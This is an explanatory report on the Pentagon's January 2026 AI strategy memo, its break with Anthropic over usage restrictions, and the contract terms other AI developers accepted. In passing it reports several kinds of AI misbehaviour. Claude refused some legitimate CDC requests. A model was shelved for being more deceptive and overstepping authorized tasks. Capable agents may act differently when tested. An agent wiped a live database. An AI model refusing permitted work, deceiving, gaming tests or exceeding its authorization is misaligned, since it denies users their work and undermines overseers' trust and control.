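Usage terms were also hard to enforce. A company can often detect misuse on its own public service by examining users' requests. On a classified network it sees much less, and may have to rely on Palantir, Amazon or the Pentagon to report violations. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but this method is imprecise. A request to summarize intercepted messages may look the same whether foreign officers or American citizens wrote them, and only summarizing the Americans' messages would have broken Anthropic's terms.

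## The January 2026 AI strategy memo

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use AI models free of company limits on lawful military use. The instruction is one sentence in a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026).

The rest of the memo is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" military and gave named officials orders, many due within 30 to 180 days, whereas the White House's AI Action Plan had made recommendations. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert the law firm wrote for contractors, groups the memo with the two others he issued that day, on data and on the Pentagon's innovation offices.

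### Seven projects and a July deadline

Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" that were to show the rest of the Pentagon how fast it should work.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Combat | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it |
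| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Faster simulation, with the results feeding back into development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons within hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence moves from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Three million staff get leading commercial models at every classification level |
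| Enterprise Agents | Office work | A playbook for building AI agents that change how routine work is done |

The memo describes each project in one sentence, and the one for Project Grant is too abstract for an outsider to be sure what it means. The project may involve using AI to estimate how a rival will react to American moves.

Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to Deputy Secretary Feinberg and Under Secretary Michael. Hegseth asked the military users who would take over each project to hold a first demonstration by July 9, 2026. This is a harder test than a demonstration by the company, which can usually make its own product work for a short time.

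Hegseth also gave every service, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the seven, and told the CDAO to rank them by speed and impact. In a speech reported by Air University, he gave the CDAO 30 days to define measures of "deployment velocity". Future funding would depend mainly on how much staff used an AI system and how it affected their missions. Budget officials would review any exercise that did not make meaningful use of AI.

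These incentives pressure commanders to use a tool even when its reliability is in doubt. The CDAO could correct for this by including accuracy when it measures a system's effect on missions. But usage is far easier to measure, and most of what the Pentagon has published about GenAI.mil is usage data.

### Access to data

AI tools need data, but Pentagon offices have long kept their data from one another. Under a 2021 memo, they were already supposed to list it in catalogs that others could search. Hegseth gave them until February 8, 2026, to send the CDAO their current catalogs, covering every classification level, and told the under secretary for intelligence to make intelligence data available on the same schedule.

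Under the memo, the CDAO may direct the release of any Pentagon data to a user who has a security clearance and a "valid purpose", as long as the release follows security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request must explain the refusal to Michael within seven days. Michael either resolves the matter or takes it to Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-highest official. For example, an agency that could previously ignore a request for repair records from a team building a maintenance model could now have its silence or refusal taken to Feinberg.

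This is an improvement for repair records. It is riskier for personnel files or the names of intelligence sources, because Hegseth did not define a valid purpose or mention privacy. The CDAO, as referee, also has an interest in the outcome because it reports to Michael. Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, described the change as a sharp reduction in internal data controls. That fairly describes the change to offices' power to refuse to share data, though Hegseth kept the clearance requirement and the security guidelines.

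### New models within 30 days

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon could not work with models that were months or years old. He directed the CDAO to set up a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". This was to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the memo requires the adoption of new models within 30 days. The memo's wording is somewhat looser, requiring the CDAO to be able to deploy a model that quickly. An official who tested a new model and rejected it would not clearly be breaking the rule. The difference may be small in practice, because the CDAO has to report its deployment speed every month and nobody has to report the models it rejected.

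In those 30 days the supplier and the Pentagon have to install the model, authorize it and connect it to existing tools. Any testing of how well it does military work has to fit into the time left. A new version can be better on average but worse at the one task a unit had carefully checked. Retraining drone software overnight carries the same risk.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the pace was extraordinary for a department that had spent years building a system for testing AI throughout its life. Kane and Chaudhry accept that the old system had to change, because testing a product once and using it indefinitely makes little sense for models that developers constantly revise. But they note that the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026 without a matching increase in evaluation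 facilities, staff or legal capacity. Each supplier may release several models a year, so the testers could face a new 30-day deadline every few weeks.

### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth had Michael set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". These include most limits specific to military AI, which came from presidents and Secretaries of Defense. But Hegseth could give the board only powers that he has himself.

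| Kind of rule | Can the board waive it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon guidance or a Secretary's memo | Yes | CDAO guidance on testing AI |
| Pentagon directive | Probably, but unclear where the directive names its own waiver official | Senior review of autonomous weapons |
| Presidential order or memorandum | No, except through a waiver procedure the president provided | The testing practices under NSM-25, in force until June 2026 |
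| Statute | No | Independent operational testing of programs the central test office oversees |
| Constitution and law of war | No | The ban on deliberately attacking civilians |
| A supplier's contract terms | No, the supplier has to agree | A developer's ban on surveillance of Americans |

The hardest question is whether the board can waive the review of autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary waive the review for urgent military need, and an under secretary's board would normally lack that authority. But Hegseth outranks the Deputy Secretary, and he made no exception for the directive when he gave the board its authority.

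Statutes also protect less than the table suggests. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act, several of which order the Pentagon to write standards or policies. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, whose work includes policy on evaluation. The board cannot abolish that committee, but the committee's policies are Pentagon documents, so the board could waive one in a particular case unless Congress had fixed what it must contain.

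Many of the rules within the board's authority should be removed. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy at length, think the removal of non-statutory barriers was long overdue. Among other things, Hegseth targeted the authorization that software needs before it may run on a network. If the Navy has already examined a program, the Army gains little by repeating all the work. But in the same sentence he listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers, and skipping a test does more than eliminate duplicate paperwork.

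Tillipman objects that the memo has no compensating controls, meaning substitute protections such as closer monitoring of a system that missed a test. Hegseth also did not require the board to give written reasons, set an end date for each waiver or tell anyone outside the Pentagon. NSM-25's framework had required all three.

### "Responsible AI" redefined

The passage on Responsible AI comes near the end, under a heading that promises "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It is one paragraph long and contains five instructions:

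- The Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses".
- It must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
- The CDAO had until April 9, 2026 to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying models.
- The under secretary for acquisition had until July 8 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services.
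- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. This instruction has no deadline.

The first is hard to apply as written. Developers tune every chatbot, and the same process that might lead a model to express political opinions also trains it to follow instructions and to say when it lacks an answer. Hegseth objected only to tuning that makes answers less truthful, which is reasonable because intelligence analysts need models that report unwelcome facts. But he offered no test for telling ideology from accuracy, and gave the CDAO 90 days to develop one.

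The second is broad because of the word "may". A usage policy can violate it without forbidding a lawful military use. A vaguely worded ban on "harmful surveillance", for example, would violate it because the ban might limit some lawful use. The "any lawful use" clause then makes the law the only limit on the purposes AI can be used for. This changes little where the law is detailed, as it is on attacking civilians, but where the law has few rules about AI, the clause removes a company's terms, which might have been the only specific limit. Anthropic refused to accept this, which led to its break with the Pentagon.

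The two instructions make Responsible AI about ideology and company restrictions. Since 2020, the Pentagon had used the term for a program about testing, traceability and being able to switch a system off. Hegseth neither repealed nor mentioned the five principles of that year.

The effect on the older rules depends mostly on the fifth instruction. The CDAO can rewrite its own guidance on the principles, but it cannot change their wording in Directive 3000.09. A rule against unintended bias shows why rewriting the guidance is difficult. If a recognition model often mistakes civilians of one ethnic group for fighters, that is clearly a military failure, and checking for it fits the memo's requirement for truthful output. A cautious official might still drop the check because it sounds like the "social ideology" that Hegseth condemned.

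### What the memo does not mention

Hegseth did not use the word "safety" in the memo, and he wrote nothing about the law of war, civilian casualties or human judgment over the use of force. He did not mention Directive 3000.09 or NSM-25, though both were in force. He also wrote nothing about independent testing, reporting AI failures, or when staff should stop using a model that performs badly.

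Leaving a rule out of the memo does not repeal it, and a six-page strategy does not have to restate the law. The memo also has at least one classified annex, which may cover some of the omitted subjects. The omissions matter more in combination with the waiver board, because the memo describes in detail which delays officials should attack without specifying which checks they should keep.

### Speed against alignment

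In a passage headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research, it means that a model does what its developers and users intend. It can also mean agreement between departments in an office, which would fit the surrounding sentences about how quickly organizations learn. The first meaning is more natural in a strategy about AI. On that reading, he was asking the military to accept models that sometimes act against its wishes.

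There is a serious case for this, because if a rival fields better AI first, American forces may lose ships and lives even if their own models behave well. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Michael has argued that the Pentagon historically deployed too little AI. In September he told reporters that the leading developer changes every month and perhaps every week, so a force tied to one model could soon be left with a poor one.

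The war with Iran gave this argument some support. Kane and Chaudhry write that in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign, Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, as saying that automated target recognition had lifted "a huge burden" from analysts. A military without such tools would have worked more slowly. However, the number of targets generated does not measure how many were correct.

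The competitive argument also tends to be self-reinforcing. Lawfare, a national security law publication, notes that an arms race pushes militaries to prepare for the worst case, and that uncertainty about AI makes the push stronger. Hegseth did not name China in the memo or estimate any rival's progress. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later, and the other replied that winning a race is not itself a strategy.

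The risks of misaligned models became more concrete during 2026. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters relayed a report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

The 30-day rule did not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra because the clock starts at public release, and OpenAI did not release the model. The Pentagon's protection therefore came entirely from the developer. Hegseth's rule makes the military depend heavily on companies to decide whether a model behaves well enough to release, even though he would not let them decide how the military may use it. If OpenAI had kept to its schedule, the CDAO would have needed to be ready to deploy the model by November. Its testers would have had less than a month to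 find the deception, and DARPA warns that a capable agent may detect a test and behave differently during it. A less careful company might release a similar model, and the Pentagon's primary criteria for buying it would include speed of delivery and "objectivity" but not alignment.

How much this matters depends on the job. A model that oversteps its instructions while filling in travel forms causes annoyance, but an agent with access to operational systems could do far more damage. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a company whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official told the outlet that governing all of the department's agents would be nearly impossible. Hegseth set the same 30-day deadline for everything, but the European Union's AI Act offers one alternative. The Blavatnik School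 of Government's *The 30-Day problem* explains that the Act lets lower-risk uses go ahead quickly once they meet basic standards, while high-risk ones face strict oversight.

Hegseth also treated speed and alignment as a trade-off, but they partly go together. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those 2025 figures are a poor guide to current error rates because developers have since replaced the models, but the argument about trust does not depend on them. Hegseth's claim is plausible for office software and for defenses against an attack already under way. He gave no evidence for it as a general rule that also covers target selection.

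### Results by late 2026

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for demonstrations, but whether it did depends on what counts as a demonstration. Their claim that the Pentagon had made no statement about the projects' status is too strong.

Swarm Forge has made the most visible progress. On January 8, one operator in Florida used three types of armed drone to strike targets almost simultaneously, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. An official credited the event to Swarm Forge, but it took place the day before the memo's date, so the strategy can hardly have produced it. A larger trial followed, using swarms of at least four drones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) gives its dates as June 22 to 26 and says the aim was to have tested swarms ready for combat units within 90 days. The Pentagon asked for "minimal operator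 intervention" under "meaningful human command", two goals that could easily conflict. It chose 25 companies, according to Jamison's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026). Lockheed Martin says it showed its swarm software at the trial, which therefore took place before the deadline. It is unclear whether military users ran any of the demonstrations, as Hegseth had required, or whether any swarm has reached a unit.

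The Pentagon launched Agent Network on June 25 with three regional commands. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". Officials promised rigorous testing and said that the system does not select or strike targets on its own, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. This description is narrower and more reassuring than the memo's "kill chain execution", but the announcement describes what the system will do and contains no test results.

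Little public information is available about Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant or Enterprise Agents. The memo promised a single accountable leader for every project, but Vincent reported that by late November the CDAO had removed basic details of its current priorities from its website. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Barrier Removal Board with starting the effort to clear obstacles, which suggests that it has been active, but it is unclear how many waivers it has granted or which rules they covered.

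It is also unclear how quickly the Pentagon updates its models. The long wait for ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil is weak evidence, because adding a supplier should take longer than updating a model already in place. In September Michael said, without giving dates, that Maven users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Claude, so some updates were reaching classified networks.

For office staff, the limits of the software around the model may be a bigger obstacle than the model's age, and a new model every 30 days would not remove them. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil would not connect to the official's inbox or to other programs, and the official could not build agents on it. Access to that feature may vary, since the Navy had hosted training on building agents in July.

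## The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy gave officials until July to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to accept such a term since the fall of 2025. The two sides could not agree on two restrictions, and on February 27, 2026, Trump and Hegseth ordered the government to stop using the company's products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

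### Talks over GenAI.mil

The argument began with a plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil. Pentagon negotiators told Anthropic that it must drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Neither restriction was new, though Anthropic had loosened other limits. By January 2026 its policy for military use through partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Both restrictions were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, so officials evidently did not see them as a security problem then.

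From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged courteous emails and draft contract language. On January 15, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both men were blunter in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

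### The Venezuela raid

In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported on February 13 that the troops had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), but two sources told Axios the same thing. Claude's role in the raid is unclear.

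The raid mattered to the dispute because Anthropic allegedly asked afterwards whether the military had used its software. A senior administration official told Axios that the question made officials fear the company might disapprove. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says in its summary of the Axios report that Anthropic took its concerns to Palantir. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, which could be true even if it had raised concerns with Palantir.

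In a sworn declaration, Michael later described a similar incident in which an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court record does not show whether the executive's worry was legal, moral or technical. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and he wrote in his own memo that the existing terms clearly permitted it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic had no objection. The incident is poor evidence that Anthropic's restrictions got in the way of a secret raid, though a commander may reasonably dislike a supplier asking about one.

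### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated its product as essential. A defense official quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until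 Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) said "we need them and we need them now", which helps explain the second threat. It was uncertain whether the law would have allowed him to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that it depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides.

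Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, named the two uses and gave his reasons:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** He called it incompatible with democratic values and argued that it was legal, where it was, only because the law had not caught up with AI.
- **Fully autonomous weapons.** He defined these as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails do not exist.

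Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly on moral grounds, which would hold even if Claude made no mistakes, and to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

Amodei was willing to allow many military uses of Claude, including some that could contribute to killing. Claude could go on supporting intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning, cyber operations, foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital. In June he said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's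 red lines.

Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off the attack. Because Amodei's statement refers to taking humans out "entirely", it could be read as permitting these supervised weapons.

### From the president's post to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that time.

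A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' questions about civilian planes. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that a designation could apply only to work on Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the wider ban.

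Civilian agencies moved quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders. The armed forces could not move as fast. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, with the help of Anthropic's tools, hours after the break.

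The formal paperwork followed the announcement. Michael approved a four-page risk memo on March 2, Hegseth made the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on March 4. The letter was much narrower than his post and excluded the company from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems.

Negotiations continued in the meantime. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that "I think we are very close here", two days after writing that Anthropic was an "unacceptable national security threat". It is hard to see how he could have fully believed both. The same day, the press published an internal post in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about safeguards. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. On March 5, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologized for the post's tone and offered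 the military Claude at nominal cost during the transition. It is unclear whether the leak ended the talks.

Also on March 5, the date the court gives, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days (about September 1). The order also covered defense contractors, whose current and future contracts were to include the ban.

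### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's central argument was that authority over how the country fights belongs to elected officials and the commanders under them, who answer for it, rather than to a software company. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, makes a more careful version of the argument. It says that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, change it or attach conditions to it may create an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

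Michael gave one concrete example of a veto. According to his declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. A restriction with exceptions that only the supplier can grant does give the supplier a say in operations, even if Anthropic meant this as flexibility, and an officer under attack cannot wait for the company to answer the phone. Amodei replied that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use and that Anthropic had never sought a role in operational decisions.

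The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude. In his memo, Michael warned that the company might disable the model or alter its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic responded with sworn evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what staff ask it. Each new version is a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this. Its lawyers instead cited the risk that Anthropic might hide unwanted behavior in a future version.

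That risk is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned and tests can miss problems. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that a developer's safeguards can accidentally obstruct legitimate government work, but it is not evidence of sabotage. Any developer could hide behavior in a model, but in the government's view Anthropic was different because its public criticism had lost it the Pentagon's trust.

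Finally, Michael objected that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The Constitution already limits surveillance, and the law of war and Directive 3000.09 already govern autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would not have hindered the military at the time, and removing them would have gained it little in practice, so the two sides were mostly fighting over future uses.

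### Commercially bought data on Americans

Amodei's example of a legal gap best shows what the two sides disagreed about. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, but a capable model could combine millions of them into a detailed account of each person's life, which would once have taken more analysts than any agency employs.

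Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office lawfully buys location records collected by phone apps and wants Claude to analyze them.

| Task | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Track foreign military officers abroad | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search phones seen near an American base for a suspected foreign spy | Probably allowed as counterintelligence, but the search covers many Americans | Allowed if the law permits the search |
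| Add browsing records and profile every resident of an American city | Barred | Allowed unless the law forbids it |

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in substance about profiling a whole city. Anthropic would have refused even if government lawyers had approved it, because it thought the law was inadequate. The Pentagon wanted to keep the option of doing anything the law allowed, whether or not it planned to use it.

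The main problem in the spy hunt is who decides what counts as "mass" surveillance. Both sides supported catching spies, and Amodei did not say in his statement how many Americans' records a search would have to include to qualify. The Pentagon did not want a company to interpret the term. But Anthropic's practical power would have been limited, because the restriction was purely contractual and the company could not see how staff used Claude.

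The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons. Neither proposed to put Claude in charge of one immediately, and Amodei accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary. They disagreed about who should judge when the technology was ready. Senior Pentagon officials review this, but the department's leaders can waive or rewrite the review, whereas they could not change a contract without Anthropic's consent.

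The same weakness affects some of the privacy rules. When the two sides broke with each other, Biden's NSM-25 framework still barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights. Trump rescinded it about three months later. "Any lawful use" offers less protection than it seems to, because a president acting alone can remove some of the limits.

The Pentagon's best answer is that Congress should close gaps in privacy law, and that a company's terms are a poor substitute because they cover only its own product. This is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic to protect Americans' privacy, but a weaker reason to punish the company, which accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Ending the contract in the ordinary way would have preserved both principles.

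### Contracts and the removal of Claude

Losing Pentagon contracts probably cost Anthropic little directly, because the Pentagon had committed little money to its 2025 agreement with the company. Sources conflict on what happened to the company's contracts. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon canceled them, but government lawyers later argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California said the reason was its March 26 order, which suspended the measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

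The larger danger was to Anthropic's other business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The estimate came from an interested party, and the court order largely prevented the outcome it described. The government pointed to the company's growth that spring, but most of that growth came after the order.

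Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the Maven Smart System had switched "months ago". Vincent reported that Michael also said users found Grok much faster than Claude and ChatGPT, though Michael gave no test results. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The worry about a supplier's veto was strong largely because of this reliance, which the Pentagon could have reduced by adding other suppliers without blacklisting anyone.

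On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story. By then a California judge had ruled the measures illegal, but a federal appeals court had upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13.

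The government never stopped dealing with Anthropic altogether. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it offered for defending computer systems against hackers, and gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. News reports around that time said NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and it is unclear whether the department's statement in October covers the agency's use of Mythos.

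## Contract terms accepted by other AI developers

On February 27, 2026, the day Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had made a similar deal days before, Google followed in April, and by May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies. All eight accepted some version of a lawful use standard, which Anthropic had refused to accept without two exceptions. Only OpenAI appears to have published any of its contract wording, so most information about the others comes from press reports.

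### OpenAI's agreement

*Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) describes the agreement as OpenAI's first contract for classified operations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

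The contract's limits are narrower than the red lines. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the limit does not apply to an approved weapon, because no policy requires human control of it. The contract also calls for rigorous testing of AI in autonomous weapons, but the directive already required that.

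On surveillance, the first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing authorities it listed. These included the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978; and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence. The published wording did not mention data the government buys, which was Amodei's main example of a gap in the law.

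The Intercept (2026) reported that critics found the wording vague and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stricter terms within days. Under language added on March 2, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon agreed that this rules out deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but that assurance is not in the new contract language OpenAI quotes.

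The amendment gave OpenAI much of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. The contract would bar using purchased records to profile every resident of an American city, because that is deliberate tracking. A search for one foreign spy among the phones seen near a base is harder to classify, because the office running it could say it was not deliberately tracking the Americans whose phones were included. The new sentence also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which leaves some room to argue that lawful surveillance is still permitted.

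OpenAI puts more weight on its technical limits. It runs the models only in the cloud and does not supply copies for "edge devices", such as the computer on board a drone. It also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software and model training that stop prohibited uses. The stack includes classifiers, programs that screen for violations, which OpenAI can update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. If this works as described, OpenAI can check for itself whether the Pentagon respects the limits. Anthropic could not do this because it was unable to see what staff asked Claude on classified networks.

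OpenAI argues that a cloud service cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. This is more persuasive for a drone that loses its radio link to jamming than for a weapon with a dependable connection, such as a gun defending a base, because a distant model could in principle choose the gun's targets. In that case, protection would come from OpenAI's safety software and staff, because the contract's wording on weapons is weak.

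It is odd that the Pentagon accepted this, because Hegseth had said that no supplier would hold a veto over the military, and a classifier that blocks a lawful request works much like a veto. He may have objected more to Anthropic's written conditions, and its public defense of them, than to technical limits. The Pentagon was also about to lose the main model on its classified networks and needed a replacement quickly.

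### xAI and Google

xAI's deal to put Grok on classified systems became public on February 23, but its terms did not. xAI probably had less to give up than OpenAI, since its published policy did not name conventional weapons.

Google amended its existing Pentagon contract in late April. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays a report that the Pentagon can use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google confirmed only in general terms that it supports classified projects.

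According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that Google's models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google cannot veto how the government uses them. The oversight qualification makes sense for weapons, where it resembles the language of Directive 3000.09, but it is strange for surveillance because an official's supervision does not make it acceptable to profile millions of Americans.

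Google's larger difference from OpenAI is technical. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Officials can therefore have Google change a filter that blocks a request they consider lawful, whereas OpenAI could refuse to make such a change.

Google still turns down some work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Declining a project keeps Google's engineers from building a particular weapon, but it does not limit how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

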